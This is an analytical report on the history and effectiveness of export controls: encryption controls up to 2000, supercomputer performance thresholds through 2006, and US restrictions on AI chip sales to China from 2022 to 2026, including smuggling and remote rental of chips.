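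From 1996 members of Congress introduced bills to loosen the controls, later under the name Security and Freedom through Encryption, or SAFE. President Clinton threatened a veto, and supporters never had the votes to override one. But in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced on 16 September that it would make similar changes itself. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, made the announcement. By conceding before the vote, the administration kept the power to write the rules and to tighten them later.

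The controls also depended on allied governments, whose support was weakening. In 1998 American diplomats persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting commercial satellite traffic and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies, and their governments became much less willing to help keep encryption weak.

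### The January 2000 rule and what remains

The new regulation, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. It let companies sell encryption of any key length to non-government customers in almost every country. A company had to submit the product for a technical review first, but could generally ship it after 30 days unless officials objected. Companies could also sell widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone could post open-source code online after sending officials a copy or the web address. The regulation kept the ban on exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

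The US government kept tighter limits on specialised products for foreign governments and on equipment for large communication networks, both of which matter greatly to the NSA. Later in 2000, the European Union ended controls on exports among its members and close partners, and the United States dropped the waiting period and the separate treatment of government customers for the same countries.

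Some of this system still exists. *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the current rule from what is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to request a classification before selling certain products, including high-capacity network equipment with keys longer than 80 bits, and to report many of those sales twice a year. Makers of less sensitive products can usually classify them themselves, though many must send the bureau a yearly list. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to give notice only if it uses non-standard cryptography, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

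Requests and reports go to a reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is headquartered. The government has largely stopped trying to delay the spread of strong encryption, but it still learns a good deal about who sells what.

### What the controls achieved, and what they left behind

The National Research Council's committee thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide by more than a trivial amount. The controls had clearly reduced foreign sales of American encryption, and few foreign companies had filled the gap with products that were as easy to use. The committee also pointed out that most Americans, who faced no legal limit, did not encrypt much either. Lack of interest therefore explains some of the delay, and nobody has a good way to separate its effect from that of the controls.

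The web browser is the clearest example of how export controls delayed strong encryption abroad. Netscape had a 128-bit version for Americans in April 1995, but until 2000 most foreign customers could not legally get an American browser with full-strength encryption, except for connections to banks and a few other approved businesses. The delay lasted nearly five years, just as people were starting to put their correspondence and shopping online.

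Intelligence agencies had good reason to value export controls even when the results were weak. At a listening station, they have a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If hardly anyone uses encryption, an encrypted message stands out as interesting. Diffie and Landau estimate that even 40-bit encryption on a few percent of the world's messages would have made this sorting very difficult, although the agencies could have broken any single message. The NSA therefore cared more that most people used no encryption than that a few used a weak kind.

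The controls delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption by some years, but they only slightly hindered determined individuals and did almost nothing to stop major powers, which designed their own. The committee reported that some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice. After 1991, a dissident or a criminal could download PGP. Companies could also get round the rules legally by selling a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added it. RSA Data Security, the American company behind the two approved 40-bit algorithms, announced a partnership with the Chinese government in which Chinese scientists would write new encryption software.

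Software also continued to support weak encryption after the law that had called for it ended. Web servers and browsers had needed "export-grade" options to communicate with foreign versions, and many programmers never removed them. In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could tamper with a connection could ask the server for its export-grade option, and a bug made many browsers accept the weak key the server sent, even though they had never requested it.

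That key was 512 bits long, the most the 1992 export deal allowed. That length is weak for a public-key system, which needs a much longer key than the ones in the table because attackers can use shortcuts instead of trying every value. By 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key in less than eight hours with about $100 of rented computing. The researchers demonstrated the attack by impersonating the NSA's public website.

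Another group announced Logjam that May. It used a similar trick against the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute, and they estimated that this exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites. Browser makers fixed both problems quickly, and there is little public evidence that criminals exploited either one. Still, a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption in the 1990s had left Americans open to attack fifteen years after it ended.

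### Enforcement or cost

Anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption by 1991, and officials must have known by the time they began investigating Zimmermann that they could not recall PGP. Yet the main controls lasted until nearly nine years after 1991, which suggests that they did not fall simply because nobody could enforce them. They lasted that long because the government was mostly enforcing them against a few large American companies, which had offices, shareholders and a lot to lose. Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the law even while they lobbied against it.

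The cost of obeying the controls changed much more during those years. In 1990 few people outside banks and governments wanted to buy encryption. By 1999 every online shop needed it, American companies were losing sales to firms like Brokat, and the code-breaking contests had shown customers how little protection the export versions gave. The administration gave way when these losses led members of Congress to vote for looser controls, a few months after the appeal judges ruled for Bernstein and with an election coming.

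But the cost became hard to defend largely because the controls could not stop the people they were aimed at. If export limits had kept strong encryption from hostile governments and terrorists, Congress might have accepted some lost sales, as it does for missiles. PGP and the surveys of foreign encryption products mattered mainly because they made it hard to say what the country was getting in return for those lost sales, even though the law could still be enforced against Microsoft.

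The other causes played more limited roles. Open publication made the rest possible, though it had little effect on the mass market for almost two decades. The code-breaking records made the compromises at 40 and 56 bits untenable, which left a choice between strong encryption and encryption too weak to be useful. The Bernstein case probably explains why the 2000 rule treated source code so generously, although the bureau itself cited the rise of open-source development as a reason. Even the military had begun to want change, because it hoped to save money by buying commercial software and needed that software to be secure.

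The limits that survived support this reading. Large network equipment has few makers, few customers and little to do with online shopping, so the government can still control it with restrictions that industry tolerates. The mass-market controls survived until millions of ordinary customers wanted encryption. If ease of copying were the whole explanation, they should have collapsed soon after PGP. A physical product that many people want could create the same pressure, as exporters of ever-faster computers were already arguing.

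## Supercomputer export thresholds, 1980s to 2006

In the early 1980s a supercomputer filled a room, cost millions of dollars and came from one of a few American companies, whose engineers stayed in touch with the buyer. This made it about as easy to control as any physical product. By 1999 an ordinary desktop computer could outperform the supercomputers of the 1970s. American officials spent much of the 1990s raising the performance threshold that legally defined a supercomputer, so that it would not cover ordinary office computers.

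### CoCom and the computers it withheld

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members and lasted until 1994. No treaty bound the members, and each government enforced the common lists of controlled goods under its own law. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States also controlled re-exports, or later sales from one foreign country to another. Smugglers used false paperwork and third countries to get Western mainframes and some supercomputers to the Soviet Union.

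*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired a Western high-performance computer and put it to use. The most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million floating-point operations a second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. China's defence technology university in Changsha set out to build its own equivalent of the Cray-1 in 1978. Its second machine passed state testing in 1992 with 400 million operations a second, about a fiftieth of the rating of the largest Cray of the time.

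CoCom did not cause all of this gap. Soviet factories could not make fast, reliable processors in quantity, and Soviet agencies wasted much of what they smuggled in. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Nobody has separated the embargo's effect from the effect of these problems.

One breach of the embargo is a better sign that it withheld something useful. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian state company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom had banned, and Soviet submarines became quieter.

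The controls also gave other countries a reason to build their own machines. India's weather service got a Cray in 1986, but under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian institutes then combined ordinary Western processors into a machine called the Param, which reached 1.5 billion operations a second in 1992 and was sold to buyers in Canada, Germany and Russia. In 2010 the Changsha university's Tianhe-1A, which used processors from the American companies Intel and Nvidia, became the fastest computer in the world. CoCom's rules delayed the Soviet Union and China in getting supercomputers, perhaps by a decade for the most powerful machines, but did not prevent either from building nuclear weapons or missiles.

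### A threshold in MTOPS

At first officials could list the supercomputers they controlled by name, without a formula. When Japanese companies began to make supercomputers, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to jointly control exports of about ten named machines, and added new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations a second. Cheap computers were already too widespread to control. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT, because factories in many countries were making millions of them.

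In 1990 CoCom adopted a general measure of computing power called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS was roughly a million floating-point operations a second. An official could calculate a machine's rating from its specifications, without running any software. The formula counted how many operations each processor could do in a second, gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers (a 32-bit operation counted for two-thirds of a 64-bit one) and combined the results for all the processors.

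An exporter compared the rating with the limit for the buyer's country. If the rating exceeded the limit, the exporter needed a licence, which might require round-the-clock surveillance of the machine or regular checks of its usage records. From January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). Close allies in tier 1 faced no limit. Tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had separate limits for civilian and military buyers. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq, could buy essentially nothing.

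The first two rows below show the minimum performance at which the United States classed a computer as a supercomputer. Weaker machines could still need an ordinary licence. The later rows show the limits for tier 3. Dates refer to the announcement or rule.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian limit compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | – |
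| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The same | About 13 times, for ordinary processors |

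From June 1991 to January 2002 the civilian limit rose 974-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. That was faster than individual processors improved, because manufacturers were also putting more of them in each machine. But the limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. While it was fixed, it became stricter in practice because ordinary products kept catching up with it. The same happened to the 40-bit limit on exported encryption in those years.

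In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new formula multiplies each processor's speed on 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second (teraflops), by a weight, and adds up the results:

APP = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r* is a processor's speed and *w* is its weight, which is 0.9 for the vector processors found in specialised supercomputers and 0.3 for all others. A machine with ordinary processors therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops. The weights were meant to keep the rules strict for rare machines while easing them for common ones. If one MTOPS is about a million operations a second, 2.5 teraflops is about 2.5 million MTOPS. On that rough conversion, the limit for ordinary processors kept doubling about every thirteen months through to 2006.

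### The space between two bounds

Until 1995, officials had no agreed method for setting the export threshold for supercomputers. They raised it when companies complained enough. When Bill Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the threshold because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to find a firmer basis for setting it.

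The study starts from three conditions for export controls. Some important military problems must need a very fast computer, some hostile countries must have the skill to use one for those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. The first condition sets an upper bound on the threshold, because a higher threshold would leave computers fast enough for the important uses uncontrolled. The third sets a lower bound, the controllability limit, below which computers are too common and too easy to obtain for controls to work. If the lower bound is above the upper one, no workable threshold exists.

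To find the controllability limit, Goodman and colleagues looked for the fastest computer that a government could no longer track. They considered each computer's size, age and price, how many units were in use, whether dealers or the manufacturer sold it, and how easily the owner could upgrade it. In 1994, for example, a small Silicon Graphics server cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen, but the two versions differed only in the number of boards plugged in. A buyer could legally import the smaller version and add processors later without the manufacturer's help.

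Several thousand machines of this type were in use by 1995, so the researchers rated them at their largest configuration. They also assumed that a new model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, when owners began to sell it second-hand. The resulting limit was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. Machines built in Russia, China and India were slower than this, so Western products set the limit.

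To find the upper bound, the researchers reviewed about 700 American military uses of fast computers and asked some of the people responsible what was the least powerful computer that would do the job. One group of uses, which included sonar development and some radar processing, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, which included detailed military weather forecasts, needed at least about 10,000. In 1995 a workable threshold therefore lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3.

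Most military uses already required less computing power than the controllability limit. The study concluded that it was no longer possible to control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Large computers were still useful for refining weapons without testing them, but only advanced nuclear states were likely to attempt this.

The controllability limit rose mainly through the use of ordinary processors in groups. In the 1980s a supercomputer had a few very fast, custom-designed processors. By the mid-1990s a workstation processor could match one from a late-1980s Cray, and manufacturers were putting as many as 64 in one cabinet for companies that wanted to run large databases. The performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold in three years. Supercomputer makers turned to the same processors because only mass-market sales could cover the billions of dollars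 it cost to develop them.

People could also network separate workstations into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues decided not to base the limit on clusters, because the slow connections between machines slowed them down on many problems. In one test with a weather model, a cluster took four times as long as a single Cray processor and gained little from having more than eight workstations. Clusters are very well suited to other problems, such as code-breaking, where each computer can try its own share of the keys and hardly needs to communicate with the rest.

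### What the auditors found

GAO accepted much of the study's account of technical trends but thought its central claim lacked evidence. The study never calculated what it would cost to control machines below the limit. Its estimate of how many units were too many to track was vague, somewhere between 200 and several thousand. GAO found that few foreign companies sold comparable machines to tier 3 countries, and that Japan and Germany had similar controls. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study called anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

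These are fair criticisms of the evidence, but the lack of foreign suppliers does not refute the study, because Goodman and colleagues were mainly worried that dealers and second-hand buyers would pass on American machines. There was some evidence of leakage, even of machines that companies were supposed to track. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

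After the 1996 change, the US government knew less about which buyers had which computers. It issued 395 licences in the 1995 fiscal year but only 42 in 1997, and 77 high-performance computers went to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. Inspectors could visit some of them, but a visit could confirm only where the computer was. To find out what it was calculating, experts would have had to search its files. By early 2002 the United States had more than 700 overdue checks in China, where the Chinese government decided when inspectors could come.

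By 2000, people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). That was two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. An Indian laboratory on an American list of suspected weapons developers was advertising its own cluster design. GAO called the whole system ineffective and MTOPS an outdated measure, because it depended mainly on processor speed and took little account of memory or the connections between processors.

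Officials set the new limit slightly above 26,000 MTOPS, the performance of an eight-processor machine they expected to be widely available in early 2001. Military needs had little influence on the choice. A follow-up study by the Stanford group had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22 and did not examine what Russia or China could do with such machines.

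In 2002 the government raised the limit further, to 190,000 MTOPS, predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to because they saw no market. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the level on the market and what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

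In the first of its two later reports, GAO criticised the government for controlling machines that anyone could imitate with a cluster of smaller computers. The second report criticised it for freeing machines that hardly anyone yet made. Both criticisms can be right, because a cluster is a good substitute for a single large machine in some uses and a poor one in others. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that they did not match a single large machine. The limit of 190,000 therefore allowed some buyers in China and Russia to get a more convenient machine than they could have built. But by then the government had stopped asking which uses it wanted to prevent, and without an upper bound it had no reason to stop raising the limit at any particular number.

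The United States also raised its limit without its allies. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, and its members still had a limit of 28,000. State Department officials worried that acting alone would make other agreements harder to reach.

### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

In August 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices rated above 2,000 MTOPS. American law at the time required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above that level to a tier 3 country, and to wait ten days for objections. Apple used the rule in a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. That was an exaggeration, since Apple could sell the G4 freely in most of the world, but the government was still in the ridiculous position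 of restricting exports of a home and office computer.

President Clinton had already announced an increase in July, but Congress required a waiting period. The notification level rose to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000, according to Senate testimony by GAO's Johnson (2000), so the notification requirement stopped applying to the G4 after about five months.

In April 2000 Japan's trade ministry put export controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 because the console processed images fast enough that it might help guide missiles. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of the equipment out of the country needed permission, which in practice meant anyone taking more than one console. Sony had launched the console in Japan the month before and sold close to a million within days.

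The worry about consoles had some basis. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 PlayStation 2s into a cluster for around $50,000. In theory it could do half a trillion operations a second, which exceeded the American limit for a single machine even after a discount for the console's less precise arithmetic. In practice the consoles had too little memory to be much use for serious science. But to stop someone from repeating the experiment, a government would have had to track every games console in the world.

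### Rising thresholds and falling caps

Governments could escape these embarrassments by raising the threshold. Each increase gave up control over some military uses, but faster machines kept making new ones possible, and the United States mainly wanted to stay ahead. A falling compute cap would instead have to move towards ordinary machines.

Goodman and colleagues had already observed that the minimum computer for a given task tends to get smaller as algorithms and software improve, and that scientists with poor hardware may have the most reason to improve them. The controllability limit rises at the same time, which further narrows the range of thresholds that could protect a particular task. The sonar and radar work needed 7,000 MTOPS, which was above the limit of 4,200 in 1995, but better hardware alone had raised the limit to 7,600 two years later. If a new algorithm had halved the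 requirement to 3,500, no workable threshold could have protected the work even in 1995.

A cap on AI training could start much further above the power of ordinary computers than the MTOPS limits did, because the largest training runs use so many chips. But the MTOPS limits applied only to exports, mostly to about fifty countries, and an American could buy a Power Mac without telling anyone. If a training cap fell to the level of desktop computers, it would also apply to domestic owners.

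## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has not limited how many its own companies may buy. Like the old supercomputer rules, these controls use a limit on processing speed, which the government has already raised once. However, only a handful of companies can supply a leading AI chip in 2026, whereas by the late 1990s people could build a fast computer out of ordinary processors.

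### Why so few companies can make the chips

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the market. AMD is its main American rival, and Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres. All four rely mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC uses lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for the finest patterns.

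Chinese engineers can design good AI chips, and Huawei has sold its own since 2019, but manufacturing them is harder. ASML took about two decades to get its best chipmaking machines working, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Much of TSMC's advantage also comes from tacit skill in running a factory.

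The "foreign direct product rule" extends American law to these foreign companies. A chip made abroad with American software or equipment can need an American licence. Nearly every advanced factory uses some American equipment, so the United States can control most of the supply as long as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea cooperate.

A server with eight of the chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and 100,000 H100s with their cooling draw about 140 megawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide, but a single server fits in a crate, so the controls work best before the chips are sold.

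### The rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

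BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the second limit. It also added a limit on speed per square millimetre, to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but plenty of fast memory, so it ran trained models well.

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in these rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840.

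| Rule | Limit in TPP | The same in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: one chip, above which sales to China need a licence | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| January 2025: quota for most countries through 2027 (never enforced) | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| January 2026: one chip, below which BIS will consider sales to China | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| November 2026: compute that one data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence | 12 million | About 760 |

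The quota in the second row comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. About eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes would have got almost none. Most of the rest would have had national quotas, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. Harithas (2025) warned that countries in the middle group might form a bloc of their own.

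In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The quotas were the closest the United States has come to capping compute in countries that are not its adversaries. Their quick end is discouraging for anyone who wants a wider cap, although the allied governments were objecting to a limit the United States did not accept for itself.

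### The H200, which Beijing mostly refused

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

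The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result, and that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half its US sales of that product. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, even though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for the same chip if it is going to a Chinese company's data centre outside China.

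The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from strict exclusion towards managed access. The level at which BIS presumes refusal rose more than fourfold in 27 months, about as fast as the earlier MTOPS limits on supercomputers rose. However, a single increase is weak evidence of a trend, and the H200 still needs a licence.

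From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer went into use, because the Chinese government wanted companies to depend less on American technology and began to let in small numbers only in August. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese government, not the American one, was now keeping these chips from Chinese companies.

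Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. At roughly $25,000 a chip, that is about 100,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with 600,000 in storage unless most of those were sold in other quarters or nobody had yet paid for them. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

### Smuggled and rented chips

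*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips if each needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The smuggled supply would then be about as large as the supply the US government approved.

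The firm compares the number of chips that leave the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and has consistently found too few there. Its published evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times the value of servers from Taiwan that Taiwan reports sending to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sends them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may export.

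Nanos and his co-authors therefore looked at prices. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. From these statistics, they estimate that at least $11 billion worth of AI chips reached China this way in 2026.

The prices are good evidence that large numbers of AI servers are getting past the controls, but they do not support the full estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which need less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or private data that the firm sells to subscribers. The true figure could also be higher, since smugglers have a strong incentive to misdescribe what they ship.

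Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore legally rent restricted chips in Malaysia.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left this gap open on purpose. Renting let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American firms and preserved the option of cutting them off later. But *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 officials began to work out how much Chinese companies were renting, after the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew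 attention to the practice.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed blacklisting the company for months, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. On 23 November, after press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive had turned the case into a scandal, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its Entity List of restricted buyers.

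If those reports are accurate, the delay is more worrying than ordinary smuggling, because one customer buying billions of dollars of chips from one supplier should be about the easiest case to investigate.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its response to overseas rental on 16 November. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment.

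A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides these applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres that already had them have until mid-February 2027 to get one.

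Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At peak speed they would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP, and at a more realistic 40% of peak, about a year. A Chinese company could do useful research below the limit but could not train a model on the scale that the largest developers do. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several if they are linked to work as one. A company could therefore rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, which would help it run models for customers but would be much less useful for a single large training run.

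The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in a restricted country does not need a licence. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

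Some gaps remain. The limit on renting exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so BIS will have to find out what a customer is running as well as how many chips it uses. Nanos and his co-authors point out that a Chinese company may also build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. Selling chips to an American subsidiary is not an export, so BIS has little power over the sale.

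The harm to other countries was almost immediate. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

### Consumer graphics cards

The controls mostly exempt gaming graphics cards, although some can also do AI work. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls these cards potential substitutes for data centre chips in China. The exemption depends partly on speed and partly on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Marketing is a weak basis for a control because buyers can use a chip for work it wasn't marketed for.

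A limit on speed alone would not separate the two products well either. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost about $1,600 when it came out in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of the H100's rating for perhaps a fifteenth of the price. This was slightly above the 2023 limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

The H100 is worth its price because it has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the gaming card's 24, and can exchange data with other chips much faster. Chips that train a large model together have to share results constantly, so a cluster of gaming cards spends much of its time waiting for data. Gaming cards are more useful for smaller models and for running existing models.

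BIS could instead base the limit on memory and connections, but workshops in China already move processors from gaming cards onto new boards with twice the memory, and export rules cannot easily stop this once the cards are in the country. A stricter rule would also affect millions of people who only use the cards for games. For now the exemption is sensible, because consumer cards are poorly suited to training the largest models.

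### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in each scenario.

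| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects something between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops smuggling and unregulated renting.

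Enforcement clearly widens the gap in 2027, but by 2030 the result depends just as much on Chinese factories. If enforcement has no effect on Chinese production, the United States gains a lot from it in either column. But if strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, the right comparison is between the slow-growth figure for a deal and the fast-growth figure for enforcement. Both are five, so the United States would have gained nothing from enforcement by 2030, though its lead would have been larger in the meantime.

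These figures are also ratios, which can rise while China's compute grows quickly. If the American stock grew tenfold and the ratio doubled from 6 to 12, Chinese firms would still have five times as much compute as before.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

David Feith, a former US official who wants stricter enforcement, cites an estimate that production on the American side in 2026 is equivalent to about 6.89 million B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, and that Huawei's is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000. By that estimate, the American side would make 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei. Feith adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the shortage of advanced chips a major constraint.

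That gap is much larger than Rhodium's because it covers one year's production, counts only one Chinese company and leaves out what China buys, smuggles and rents. If domestic production is anywhere near this low, Chinese firms must get most of their compute from foreign chips, which would explain why enforcement changes Rhodium's 2027 figures so much. The Huawei estimate is very uncertain, since its upper end is more than twice its lower end.

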